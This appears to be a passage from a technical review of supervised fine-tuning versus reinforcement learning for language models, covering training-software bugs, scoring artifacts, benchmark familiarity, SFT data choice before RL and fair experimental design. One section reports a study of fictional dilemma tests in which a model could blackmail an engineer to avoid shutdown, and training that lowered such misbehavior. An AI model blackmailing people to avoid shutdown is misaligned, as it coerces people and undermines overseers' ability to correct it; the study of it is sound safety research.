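Every row used the same data and training method, yet the bugs lowered the score by 5.7 points, more than many published gaps between SFT and RL. The optimizer bug caused nearly all of the drop. Fixing the loss averaging added 0.6 to 0.8 points, not much more than the variation between seeds.

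Both bugs show up in the training logs. The optimizer bug made the reported gradients much smaller than in other software and shifted the average loss, while the averaging bug made the loss fluctuate from step to step. A researcher can confirm whether either bug is present by repeating the SFT run in a second framework, as Limozin and colleagues did with verl. A test that takes much less compute is to make one update on a small batch processed all at once, then repeat the update with the batch split into pieces of unequal length. The resulting weights should match except for rounding error, and either bug would make them differ.

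The bugs favored the mixed methods because those ran entirely in verl. Verl doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the optimizer bug could weaken only the SFT baselines. Comparisons of SFT with RL run the same risk whenever the two use different software. Hou and colleagues, for example, ran RL in verl and SFT in Llama-Factory. They used DeepSpeed's Stage 3 setting, so the optimizer bug shouldn't have affected their results, but the averaging bug may have, because Llama-Factory still had it in April 2026. Their mini-batches held one response each, so the bug would have given every response the same total weight regardless of length. Judging by the table above, that probably did little harm to their results.

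### Weak settings and the mixed methods

A baseline can also be weak because nobody tuned it. The SFT baseline in the paper that introduced SRFT, one of the mixed methods, was trained with a learning rate ten times lower than in the other papers and twice the batch size. When Limozin and colleagues repeated SFT, the model averaged 48.3% with those settings and 53.8% with the other papers' settings. SRFT scored 55.9% on the same benchmarks, so its lead over SFT shrank from 7.6 points to 2.1.

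A baseline may be poorly tuned if its settings differ a lot from those other researchers use for the same model and data, or if the paper reports careful tuning for its new method but only one learning rate for the baseline. The remedy is to try several learning rates and training lengths for SFT, as Chaudhry did for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and choose among them using problems that are not in the test.

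Limozin and colleagues examined five mixed methods, all of which used the same 46,000 problems. They reran LUFFY and ReLIFT and took the other three methods' scores from the original papers. The OOD score in the table is an average over ARC-Challenge, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

| Method | How it combines SFT and RL | Mathematics (%) | OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | Adds one expert solution to every seven rollouts | 46.3 | 58.0 |
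| ReLIFT | Alternates RL with SFT on problems the model fails | 48.8 | 56.2 |
| Prefix-RFT | Has the model finish solutions that an expert began | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| HPT | Uses SFT if every rollout fails and GRPO otherwise | 52.7 | 59.0 |
| SRFT | Adds an SFT loss and an RL loss in every batch | 53.2 | 62.5 |
| Corrected SFT | No RL | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| Corrected SFT, then GRPO | One after the other | 57.0 | 59.9 |

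In mathematics, corrected SFT followed by GRPO beat every mixed method by at least 3.8 points, and corrected SFT beat three of them without any RL. (LUFFY's own paper reports 50.1% rather than 46.3%, which is still below corrected SFT.)

However, the full run used more computation than some of the methods it was compared with. Based on Limozin and colleagues' figures, SFT followed by 500 steps of GRPO took roughly twice as many operations as LUFFY. They also tried a shorter version with 50 GRPO steps and a higher learning rate, which took about half as many operations as LUFFY. This version scored 55.6% in mathematics and 59.2% on the OOD tests, so extra computation doesn't explain the result.

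SRFT kept a 2.6-point lead on the OOD tests. Most of it comes from GPQA-Diamond, where SRFT scored 46.4% and SFT followed by GRPO scored 40.6%. That benchmark has only 198 questions, so a single run's score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The SRFT score also comes from the SRFT paper, which may have tested the model slightly differently. Running both models through the same test several times would show whether the lead is real.

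The gap was far larger with Llama-3.1-8B, which starts out weaker at mathematics. SFT followed by GRPO averaged 43.7% on five mathematics benchmarks, while the best mixed method reached 21.5%. Earlier papers had given Llama a simplified prompt because it seemed unable to follow the full one. After corrected SFT, it followed the full prompt without difficulty, so poor SFT probably caused the earlier problem. When a model can't follow the format of its own training data, that is a good reason to inspect the training software.

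These findings don't prove that mixing SFT and RL is useless. The five papers presented their methods as replacements for the usual two stages, and none tested adding a mixed stage after properly trained SFT.

### Answers that the scoring program misses

Corrected SFT averaged 7.5 points lower than SFT followed by GRPO on the OOD tests, and GPQA-Diamond accounts for 5.3 of those points. The SFT model scored 24.6% on that benchmark, about what guessing among four options would give, and the score after GRPO was 16 points higher. A score at the guessing level may simply mean that the model doesn't know the answers, but a score far below it is more suspicious, because a model that always names an option should get some right by luck. The most likely explanation for such a low score is that the scoring program found no answer in many of the responses.

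The results of Hou and colleagues contain a striking example. Their comparison on twelve OOD benchmarks includes MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, and a variant called MMLU-Pro+. In the SFT runs below, each prompt had one response. The averages over ten benchmarks are calculated from the individual scores that Hou and colleagues report:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | MMLU-Pro+ | Average of the other ten | Average of all twelve |
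|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.2 | 21.0 | 37.5 | 33.8 |
| RL | 45.7 | 31.8 | 44.7 | 43.8 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's responses | 1.1 | 0.8 | 41.7 | 34.9 |
| SFT on the RL-trained model's responses | 19.4 | 13.8 | 43.2 | 38.7 |
| SFT on a 70–30 mixture | 21.3 | 15.1 | 44.5 | 40.1 |

The model trained on Qwen3-14B's responses scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing would score about 10%. It trails the RL model by 44.6 points on MMLU-Pro and 31.0 on MMLU-Pro+. These two gaps account for 6.3 of the 8.9 points between the models' averages across all twelve benchmarks. On the other ten, the RL model leads by an average of only 3.0 points.

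Leaving out the two benchmarks also weakens the evidence about which model should generate the SFT responses. SFT on the RL-trained model's responses scores 3.8 points higher than SFT on Qwen3-14B's across all twelve benchmarks, but only 1.4 points higher across the other ten. The 70–30 mixture comes within 0.3 points of RL with just one response per prompt. SFT on a mixture with 90% of its responses from Qwen3-14B averages 43.8 on the ten benchmarks, slightly more than SFT on the RL-trained model's responses alone.

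A scoring problem may also have affected the finding about the amount of data. The average score for SFT on the RL-trained model's responses rose from 38.7 to 43.7 when the training set grew to match all of RL's rollouts. Raising only the two MMLU-Pro scores to RL's level would have increased the average by 3.7 points, about three quarters of the actual gain. The counts of correct answers that used rare solution methods also come from these two benchmarks, so a scoring problem could have distorted them.

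Hou and colleagues give no reason for the near-zero scores where they report them, so a scoring problem is an inference. It could have happened in at least two ways. The test software they used normally looks for the words "answer is" followed by a letter. Their RL prompts asked for the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box, and Qwen3-14B's solutions to the same problems probably ended that way too. A model that had learned to write only the boxed letter would get no credit. But the RL-trained model was trained with the same request and still scored 45.7%, so this can't be the whole explanation. The other possibility is that the SFT model copied a long style of reasoning and reached the length limit before it answered, as some of Chaudhry's GRPO models did.

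Researchers who saved the responses can tell these explanations apart without training anything. The first step is to count how often the scoring program found an answer for each model. If the rates differ, they can rescore the same responses with a program that accepts several ways of stating an answer. Responses with no answer need a new run with a higher length limit. For multiple-choice questions, researchers can also compare the probabilities the model gives to the options, which avoids reading generated text.

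*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) shows that the choice of scoring program can greatly change the measured gain from RL. In one example, a base model ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and the RL-trained version ended with a boxed B. A program that reads only the box marks the base model wrong, although both models chose the right option. Lyu applied several public scoring programs to the same saved responses to 500 ARC-Challenge questions. RL's measured gain over the base model was 30.6 points with two programs that read only the box, but 1.0 point with one that also reads letters in the text.

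Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter base and RL-trained models, the public scoring programs reported an average gain of 22.5 points on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. Lyu's program, which treated both answer styles alike, found a gain of 4.0 points, so 82% of the reported gain came from answer format. When language models read a sample of the responses instead, the estimated share was 77%. In a 32-billion-parameter pair, format accounted for only about 2% of the gain, because the base model already boxed its answers when asked.

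Lyu compared RL with the base model rather than with SFT, and used some scoring programs on benchmarks that the programs' developers don't use them for. The 82% is therefore not an estimate for published results, but it shows that the problem can be large. Most published results of this type could be affected by it, since 13 of the 17 that Lyu surveyed came from programs that read answers out of generated text.

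A second scoring program can also be misleading. In a pilot with a Llama model, the model put its answers in different places after RL, where Lyu's program didn't read them, and the program reported a loss of 19 points. Rescoring is trustworthy only if the new program finds answers about equally often for both models.

RL sometimes keeps its lead even when SFT uses the same answer format. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) describes training for abductive reasoning, or finding the best explanation for a set of observations. SFT used synthetic solutions from the same pool of tasks as RL, with the same markers around the reasoning and the answer. GRPO with a reward for correct answers still beat SFT on every new task with Qwen3-4B, and on 9 of 11 tasks with a 7-billion-parameter model. A difference in format is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but the responses came from different sources, which could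 explain it.

### Tests that resemble the training data

Even when the scoring program can read every answer, one model may do better because its training was closer to the test. In Chu and colleagues' card game, for example, the RL model's training was closer to the test.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tried to remove such advantages by giving every model some practice before the test. They use GRPO in two steps. The model first trains on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It then trains on the benchmark's own questions without their answers, and gets a reward when its response agrees with the majority of its other attempts.

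They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other teams had trained with SFT, RL or both, including LUFFY and ReLIFT. In previously published results, the trained versions led the base model by an average of 27 points in mathematics. After the practice, the lead almost vanished. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters showed a similar pattern on MATH500, a set of competition problems:

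| Model | Published score (%) | After practice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6 | 40.5 |
| RL-trained version (Oat-Zero) | 50.0 | 46.3 |
| RL's lead | 49.4 | 5.8 |

A base model that scores 0.6% before practice and 40.5% afterward was probably failing at first to give usable answers, so familiarity with the task clearly matters. But the practice is RL on mathematics problems, so it may teach mathematical skill as well as the format. To check for memorization, Wang and Heckel had the model practice on half of MATH500 and found nearly identical scores on the two halves. This rules out memorized questions as the explanation, but not a general improvement in mathematics. The published scores also came from other teams' tests, so part of the narrowing may reflect different testing conditions.

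One trained version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept a consistent lead after the practice. Its developers had trained it with SFT on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. This suggests that SFT on a strong teacher's solutions can add abilities that a short period of RL on the base model's own attempts doesn't.

Wang and Heckel also show how much the result of SFT depends on the dataset. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on 1,000 examples from each of four public reasoning datasets, with the same training settings. Accuracy on MATH500 differed by more than 16 points between the best and worst datasets, so a researcher could have reached very different conclusions about RL depending on which one they used for the SFT baseline. Part of the spread may come from response length, because they normally cut responses off at 3,072 tokens, which would penalize a model that had learned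 to write long solutions. Repeating SFT with several datasets of equal size, and checking how many responses reach the limit, would show how much a gap between SFT and RL depends on the dataset.

A dataset that closely resembles the test raises a different problem, because it can improve the score without improving the behavior that the test is supposed to measure. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found this while trying to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one of these tests, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios and ran SFT on responses in which the model didn't take the unethical option. They compared this with a smaller dataset of conversations in which the user, rather than the AI, faces a dilemma and asks for advice. For Claude Sonnet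 4, the average rates of misbehavior on three tests were:

| SFT data | Training tokens | Misbehavior (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Scenarios like the test, with acceptable actions | about 30 million | 15 |
| Scenarios like the test, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3 |
| More data of the same type | about 85 million | 1 |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | 1 |

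The last two datasets look equally good on the dilemma tests, but not in a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of situations. Training on scenarios like the tests didn't reduce misbehavior in the audit. The model trained on advice did best there, even though its training data was much less like the tests and contained far fewer tokens.

The responses mattered as well as the prompts. For the advice data, Claude wrote a response and then revised it to fit Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Without that revision, the misbehavior rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. All these runs used SFT, so the differences between them come from the data.

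When a model improves sharply on one test and hardly at all on related ones, the training data may be too close to that test. Prompt overlap and embedding distance, which are used to compare two training sets, can also be used to compare each set with the test. A stronger check is to use another test of the same ability that nobody consulted while preparing the data, as the audit did. RL needs the same check, because Kutasov and colleagues reported similar effects when they used the same prompt sets for RL.

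## Choosing supervised data when reinforcement learning follows

The comparisons so far have mostly been between SFT and RL as alternatives, but many developers run SFT and then RL. (In Limozin and colleagues' tests, this order beat every mixed method in mathematics once the SFT software worked properly.) The score after RL is then the one that matters, and the SFT data that give the best score before RL sometimes lead to a worse score afterwards than other data would.

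A model that scores higher after SFT can leave RL with less to learn from, because RL learns only from what the model samples. Suppose one SFT dataset produces model A, which solves half of the RL prompts every time and never solves the other half. Another dataset produces model B, which solves every prompt 40% of the time. Model A scores higher, at 50% against 40%, but all of its rollouts for a given prompt get the same reward, so GRPO gets no gradient from them. With eight rollouts per prompt, about 98% of B's groups contain both right and wrong answers, so B can improve on every prompt. Real models are less extreme, but they can differ in the same way.

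### Scores before and after RL

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested how well the score after SFT predicts the score after RL by training hundreds of models over more than a million GPU-hours. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on mathematics solutions from the Llama-Nemotron dataset, then trained it with GRPO on the MATH problems. They fine-tuned Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base on the SFT data from *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, then trained them with GRPO on DeepScaleR, another set of mathematics problems. Each score is an average over seven mathematics benchmarks, with 64 attempts per problem.

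In some experiments, Kang and colleagues kept the data source fixed and varied the number of examples, the number of epochs or the learning rate. In a linear fit to the Llama results, the score after SFT accounted for only 43% of the variation in the score after RL ($R^2 = 0.43$).

Repeating the SFT data kept improving the score after SFT for longer than it improved the score after RL. Mistral's SFT score kept rising for up to four epochs, but its score after RL leveled off after two. In one comparison on MATH-500, training Llama on varied, unrepeated examples instead of repeated ones lowered its score after SFT by 5 points but raised its score after RL by 5.94 points. Still, in most of the experiments, two epochs on half the examples beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL. Kopiczko and colleagues' case for heavy repetition is based on scores after SFT alone, so it may not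 hold when RL follows.

In other experiments, Kang and colleagues kept the settings fixed and varied which examples the model saw. Training on the shortest solutions raised SFT scores faster than training on random ones, but Llama and Mistral then did worse after RL. Kang and colleagues suggest that short solutions are close to what the model already writes, so it learns them easily but gains little new reasoning from them.

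Qwen3-4B-Base had the largest mismatch between its gains from SFT and its results after RL. SFT raised its score substantially, but after RL, most of the SFT versions did no better than the base model trained with RL alone, and some did worse. Only SFT on the longest solutions, or on a mixture of the longest and shortest, clearly improved the final result.

These final scores are somewhat optimistic because Kang and colleagues ran RL at least four times for each recipe, tested several checkpoints from each run and reported the best result. Reporting the best result also favors recipes whose results vary a lot from run to run.

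### Better predictors

Kang and colleagues propose measuring two things before RL. The first is the SFT loss on held-out examples from the same dataset. With more epochs, this loss eventually rises even while benchmark scores are still improving, and models with a high held-out loss gained less from RL. The second is pass@64, estimated from 256 attempts per problem. It counts problems that the model solves only occasionally, where RL has a success to reinforce and room to improve.

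To test the predictors, they fitted a line on some of the SFT models, used it to predict the final scores of the others, and repeated this with 100 random splits. Each entry gives $R^2$ and then the rank correlation, which measures how well the predictor orders the models:

| Experiment | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, same data source | 0.57 / 0.75 | 0.88 / 0.94 | 0.87 / 0.95 |
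| Mistral, same data source | 0.29 / 0.78 | 0.79 / 0.90 | 0.57 / 0.92 |
| Llama, different selections | 0.58 / 0.69 | not comparable | 0.92 / 0.94 |
| Mistral, different selections | 0.73 / 0.70 | not comparable | 0.98 / 0.98 |

Held-out loss can't be used to rank models trained on different datasets, because some text is harder to predict regardless of what the model has learned. Pass@64 isn't affected by how predictable the text is.

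The improvement in ranking is consistent, but the $R^2$ values are imprecise. Each row is based on only 10 to 17 SFT models, and the 0.29 for Mistral has a standard error of 0.38. Kang and colleagues also left Qwen3 out of these tests because its final scores hardly depended on the SFT data.

Pass@64 can also miss a problem entirely. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems and ran the same GRPO recipe from five points in the SFT run. These are averages over three seeds:

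| SFT epochs | Entropy before RL (nats) | Pass@1 before RL | Highest pass@10 during RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 |

The model with the best pass@1 before RL did worst during RL. Pass@64 before RL did not predict this, since it stayed between 0.897 and 0.932 at every SFT depth. Aphale and Liu also measured the entropy of the model's prediction for the start of its response, which fell with longer SFT, though not at every step.

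They attribute the result to a loss of variety. A model with low entropy writes nearly identical rollouts, which tend to earn identical rewards and so give no gradient. If every problem were equally hard, more than half of all groups of eight would give no gradient once the pass rate fell below 8.3%. The 5.8-epoch model started RL well above that threshold, but in one run its pass rate had dropped to 2% by step 200. At that rate, about 85% of groups would give no gradient under the same assumption.

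The damage looks much smaller in a more thorough evaluation with 128 attempts per problem. After RL, pass@10 was 0.597 for the one-epoch model and 0.553 for the 5.8-epoch model, and all five models scored lower than they had before RL. Longer SFT did not harm a stronger model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which started RL with a pass@1 of 0.35 to 0.41. Overtraining may therefore matter most when the model solves few of its RL problems before RL starts.

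High entropy at the start of RL doesn't guarantee good results either. Aphale and Liu repeated the 5.8-epoch run with label smoothing, which spreads a little of the target probability over the whole vocabulary. This raised entropy, and pass@1 before RL rose to 0.600, but pass@10 during RL never exceeded 0.214. In *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026), two 4-billion-parameter agents began RL with similar rewards and entropy, but their results diverged under the same GRPO procedure.

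### PEAR: weighting the same data differently

Another option is to keep the dataset fixed and change how much each token counts, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*. Their SFT data for logic puzzles were about 100,000 correct solutions generated by Qwen3-8B.

They first tried loss functions from earlier work. After SFT, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 37.5% with a loss that ignores tokens the model considers unlikely, compared with 10.0% with the ordinary loss. After the same RL, both models scored 42.5%.

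Zhang and colleagues attribute such reversals to steps in the data that the model would rarely follow up as the author did. SFT gives these steps the same weight as any others, although RL will seldom visit what comes after them. Their method, PEAR, reduces the weight by using each token's importance ratio between the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and the author of the data, $\pi_\beta$:

$$\Delta_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\beta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}, \qquad L_{\text{PEAR}} = -\sum_t G_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

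The weight $G_t$ combines these ratios, and training treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. There are three versions:

| Version | Weight on token $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens |
|---|---|
| Sequence level | $\Delta_1 \Delta_2 \cdots \Delta_T$, the same for every token |
| Token level | $\gamma^{T-t}\,\Delta_{t+1} \cdots \Delta_T$, using only the tokens after $t$ |
| Block level | The token-level weight of the last token in the block, shared by the whole block |

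The discount $\gamma$ is 0.999, which makes little difference over a few tokens.

Suppose a response consists of tokens A, B and C. After A, the author writes B with probability 0.9 and then C with probability 0.8, so this continuation has a probability of 0.72. The model gives B a probability of 0.1 and then C a probability of 0.2, so its probability for the same continuation is 0.02. At token level, the weight on A is $0.02/0.72$, or about 0.03, so A counts for about 3% of what it would in ordinary SFT, however likely A itself is. The weight on B depends only on C and is $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$. Nothing follows C, so it keeps its full weight despite its low probability under the model. If A and B formed one block, both would get a weight of 0.25.

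If the sequence-level version used the exact weights and only correct responses, its expected gradient would match that of 1–0 REINFORCE, up to a constant for each prompt.

Because such long products are unstable, Zhang and colleagues limit the logarithm of each ratio to between −0.08 and 0.3. In the example, this raises the log-ratios for B and C from −2.20 and −1.39 to −0.08 each, so the weight on A becomes $e^{-0.16}$, about 0.85. A single implausible step therefore has little effect, and the weight becomes small only when many of the later tokens are less likely under the model. A hundred tokens at the lower limit would reduce it to $e^{-8}$, about 0.0003. A second clip keeps the final weight between about 0.00005 and 148. The discount also accumulates, and on its own it reduces the weight of a token 2,000 places before the end to about 0.14.

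### What PEAR gains

The puzzle scores below come from models that learned from one collection of puzzles during SFT, then trained with RL and took the test on another collection, Enigmata. The mathematics scores are averages over several benchmarks. All are pass@1 after GRPO, in percent, and PEAR is the token-level version:

| Model | Puzzles, no SFT | Puzzles, ordinary SFT | Puzzles, PEAR | Mathematics, ordinary SFT | Mathematics, PEAR |
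|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 2.8 | 8.4 | 13.1 | 9 | 12 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 2.8 | 13.1 | 38.3 | 23 | 26 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 8.0 | 49.5 | 59.8 | 39 | 44 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 15.0 | 53.3 | 61.7 | 36 | 41 |

The largest gain on puzzles was from 13.1% to 38.3%, while the other models gained 5 to 10 points. Gains in mathematics were 3 to 5 points. In mathematics, weighting each token by its own ratio instead of the ratios that follow it did worse than ordinary SFT on three of the four models, so using the later ratios does seem to matter.

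PEAR also produced a large gain on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1. After RL, the model's pass@8 on the 2025 AIME problems was 5% with ordinary SFT and 35% with PEAR. But much of this gain may have come from avoiding the damage done by ordinary SFT, which left the model with only 36% on MATH-500 after RL, compared with 63% for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 35% on the same AIME measure with either kind of SFT.

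Ordinary SFT with a light penalty for moving away from the base model is a simpler competitor to PEAR. On one of the puzzle tests, Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 30.0% after ordinary SFT and RL, 42.75% with the penalty added, and 45.0% with token-level PEAR. Most of the scores on this test are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests that it had 80 puzzles. If so, the standard error of each score is more than 5 points, and the results for token-level PEAR and the penalty are indistinguishable. Another PEAR run on the same model ended at only 22.5%. PEAR with blocks of eight tokens did best, at 68.75%, and Zhang and colleagues recommend blocks of intermediate size.

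The same test offers only weak evidence against pass@k as a predictor. The loss with the highest pass@128 before RL (60%) led to a final score of 21.25%, while ordinary SFT, with a pass@128 of 20%, led to 30.0%. But ordinary SFT's pass@128 is lower than its pass@8, which is impossible if both come from the same samples, so these figures are too unreliable to outweigh Kang and colleagues' results.

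PEAR needs the probability that the data's author assigned to each token, which researchers don't have when people or a closed model wrote the data. Zhang and colleagues tried substituting probabilities from other Qwen3 models for those of Qwen3-8B, which wrote the data. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, every substitute gave much better results than ordinary SFT, and the best one, Qwen3-32B, matched the pass@1 obtained with Qwen3-8B's probabilities. The weakest result came from the substitute whose probabilities correlated least with Qwen3-8B's (0.66, compared with 0.73 for the best substitute). This was a fairly easy test because models from one family write similarly and split text into the same tokens, so it is weak evidence about data from people or an unrelated model.

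### Familiar data and useful data

PEAR gives less weight to steps that lead to text the model wouldn't write, whereas Kang and colleagues found that short solutions, which are close to what the model already writes, prepare it poorly for RL. Both make sense if SFT has to help the model solve new problems using steps it can reproduce. Solutions the model could easily have sampled add little because RL would probably have found them anyway, and solutions made of steps it can't reproduce are no better because they won't appear in the rollouts.

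Staying close to the base model is therefore not a goal in itself. PEAR changed the model more than ordinary SFT did during the SFT stage, but less during RL. The penalty helped at a coefficient of 0.03 but was harmful at 1.0, where Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored only 8.75% after RL.

Evidence also suggests that SFT data can do harm when they are too unfamiliar to the model. *Plan Before Search* (2026) reports that SFT on valid search trajectories from a 72-billion-parameter model could still make later RL unstable, while trajectories close to the distribution of the model being trained prevented the failures. *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT* (2026) finds that the highest-scoring SFT checkpoint often isn't the best starting point for RL, because it has drifted too far from the base model.

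Variety may help with both problems. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) selected correct solutions by their sequence of reasoning steps, which simple rules can label without calling a model. From one pool, they built two sets of equal size, one varied and one whose solutions resembled one another, then ran the same SFT and RL with each. When one model had written all the solutions, Qwen3-4B-Base's pass@8 after RL was 3.4 to 6.2 points higher with the varied set across ten mathematics benchmarks. OLMo3-7B gained 16.9 points on puzzle types that were absent from the SFT data but included in RL.

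These effects are large for a change in selection alone, but a normal project would gain less because the similar set was deliberately narrow. Compared with random selection and several other methods, the improvement was 1.2% to 10.8% of the average score.

Zhang, Wu and Li also looked for the cause by testing the models before RL began, with eight attempts at each of 64 mathematics prompts. The model trained on varied solutions had both right and wrong answers on 35 prompts (54.7%), compared with 30 (46.9%) for the model trained on similar solutions, even though the latter was slightly more accurate. The difference matches the pattern of models A and B, but a gap of five prompts could easily be due to chance.

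Length is a cruder way to choose examples that teach something new. *Logics-STEM* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Alibaba reasoning model whose SFT set favors long responses because they tend to belong to harder problems. Selecting only by length lowered scores on easier benchmarks, so the final recipe kept the longest quarter of the responses and smaller shares of the shorter ones, much like the mixture that worked for Qwen3 in Kang and colleagues' experiments.

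### Whether to run SFT, and when to stop

Before choosing SFT data, a developer has to decide whether to run SFT at all, which depends on what the base model can already do. *Selective Left-Shift* (2026) covers programming languages with little training data, where most of the base model's attempts contained syntax errors. Nearly all the rollouts in a group therefore scored alike, so GRPO made no progress without SFT. Qwen3-8B-Base also reached only 15.0% on the Enigmata puzzles without SFT.

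Sometimes SFT needs to teach only the format of a solution. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), a model fine-tuned on eight corrupted examples, which taught only that format, reached 69.3% accuracy after GRPO, higher than with GRPO alone. Across all the SFT sets in the study, accuracy after SFT did not correlate significantly with accuracy after GRPO.

SFT can also leave habits that RL doesn't fully remove. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), a customer-support agent produced more answers when GRPO started from the off-the-shelf model than when it started from a model that had imitated a teacher, but those answers matched the customer's intent less well. The better starting point depends on which matters more.

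Running SFT for too long can reduce what a model gains from later RL. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, compared 2 and 32 epochs of SFT on mathematics with a 4-billion-parameter model. The extra 30 epochs raised pass@1 on MATH-500 only from 15.2% to 15.8%, but cut entropy from 0.184 to 0.024, and the model then gained much less from RL. Averaging the overtrained weights with the base model's, then resetting the neurons most responsible for overconfident predictions, restored much of the lost improvement. This could help when a checkpoint is too expensive to retrain.

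No fixed number of SFT epochs works everywhere. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes RL on a 30-billion-parameter model after 1, 8 and 16 epochs of SFT. RL collapsed when it started from the 1-epoch or 16-epoch checkpoint, although the 16-epoch model had a higher pass@1 than the 8-epoch one. The 16-epoch model also had about five times as much mismatch between training and inference, so a lack of variety may not fully explain its collapse.

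### Checks before paying for RL

A single RL run in Kang and colleagues' study took up to five days on eight GPUs. Comparing the candidate checkpoints first, along with the base model, costs far less:

1. Confirm that the data and software work. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL post-training, recommends a short SFT run for this, because a malformed dataset shows up quickly in the SFT loss but can hide for hundreds of steps in RL's noisy rewards.
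2. Sample eight responses to each of several hundred RL prompts, at the temperature RL will use, and count the prompts with both right and wrong answers. With 64 prompts, the standard error of this share is about 6 points. With 1,000, it is under 2.
3. Measure pass@64 on separate problems. For 500 problems, this takes 32,000 responses, or about 16 steps' worth of RL with 128 prompts per step and 16 rollouts each.
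4. For checkpoints trained on the same dataset, compare the held-out loss and drop any checkpoint with both a higher loss and a lower score than another.
5. Compare entropy, and read some groups of rollouts to see whether they try different approaches or repeat one solution in slightly different words.

If most groups contain only failures, the developer can choose easier RL prompts, add SFT data for the problems the model never solves, or sample more rollouts per prompt. By Aphale and Liu's formula, half the groups give a gradient when the pass rate is 8.3% with eight rollouts per prompt, 4.2% with sixteen, and 2.1% with thirty-two. If most groups contain only successes, the RL prompts are too easy, and changing the SFT data won't help much.

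When the checks disagree, short RL runs from two or three checkpoints can reveal a collapse early. Stopping a failing run at step 150 of 400, as Aphale and Liu suggest, saves 62.5% of its RL computation. Short runs are less reliable for choosing the best checkpoint, because the model that improves fastest at first may not finish highest. A developer with many candidates can instead complete RL from a few of them and fit a line from pass@64 to the final score, as Kang and colleagues did, then use the line to predict the other candidates' final scores.

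## Designing and reporting a fair comparison

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether RL beats SFT on math problems with checkable answers. They have an 8-billion-parameter model to train and a 32-billion-parameter teacher that can write solutions. They could train one copy of the smaller model with SFT on the teacher's solutions and another with RL, but this wouldn't explain any gap between the two. Training more copies in three other ways on the same prompts can narrow down the cause.

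### Five arms on the same prompts

The researcher first samples 64 responses per problem from the base model and keeps 5,000 problems that it solved at least eight times. Each arm then trains a fresh copy of the base model:

| Arm | Training data |
|---|---|
| Teacher SFT | Eight correct responses per prompt from the teacher |
| Base RFT | Eight correct responses per prompt, picked at random from the base model's 64 |
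| Refreshed RFT | Eight rounds. In each, the current model answers every prompt eight times, and SFT uses one correct answer per prompt |
| RL-copy SFT | Eight correct responses per prompt from the finished RL model |
| RL | GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt, eight passes over the prompts and no KL penalty |

The SFT arms train on each response once. All five arms share the same prompt wording, length limit and scoring program, and ideally the same training software, so that a bug or a formatting quirk can't give one arm an advantage.

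| Pair | What it isolates | What it leaves mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher SFT, Base RFT | The author of the responses | The teacher's knowledge, style and length |
| Base RFT, Refreshed RFT | Sampling from the starting model or the current one | How familiar the responses are and how good they are |
| Refreshed RFT, RL | The RL update | Wrong responses, GRPO's weights, more responses per prompt and more frequent sampling |
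| RL-copy SFT, RL | Whether SFT can reproduce RL's result from its final responses | RL's update rule and everything it sampled along the way |
| Base RFT, RL-copy SFT | What RL changed in the model's correct responses | Better reasoning, different methods and different length |
| Teacher SFT, RL-copy SFT | Which of two strong authors teaches more | The teacher's extra knowledge and the RL model's familiar style |
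| Teacher SFT, RL | Nothing by itself | All of the above |

The other three possible pairs each combine the differences from two of these rows.

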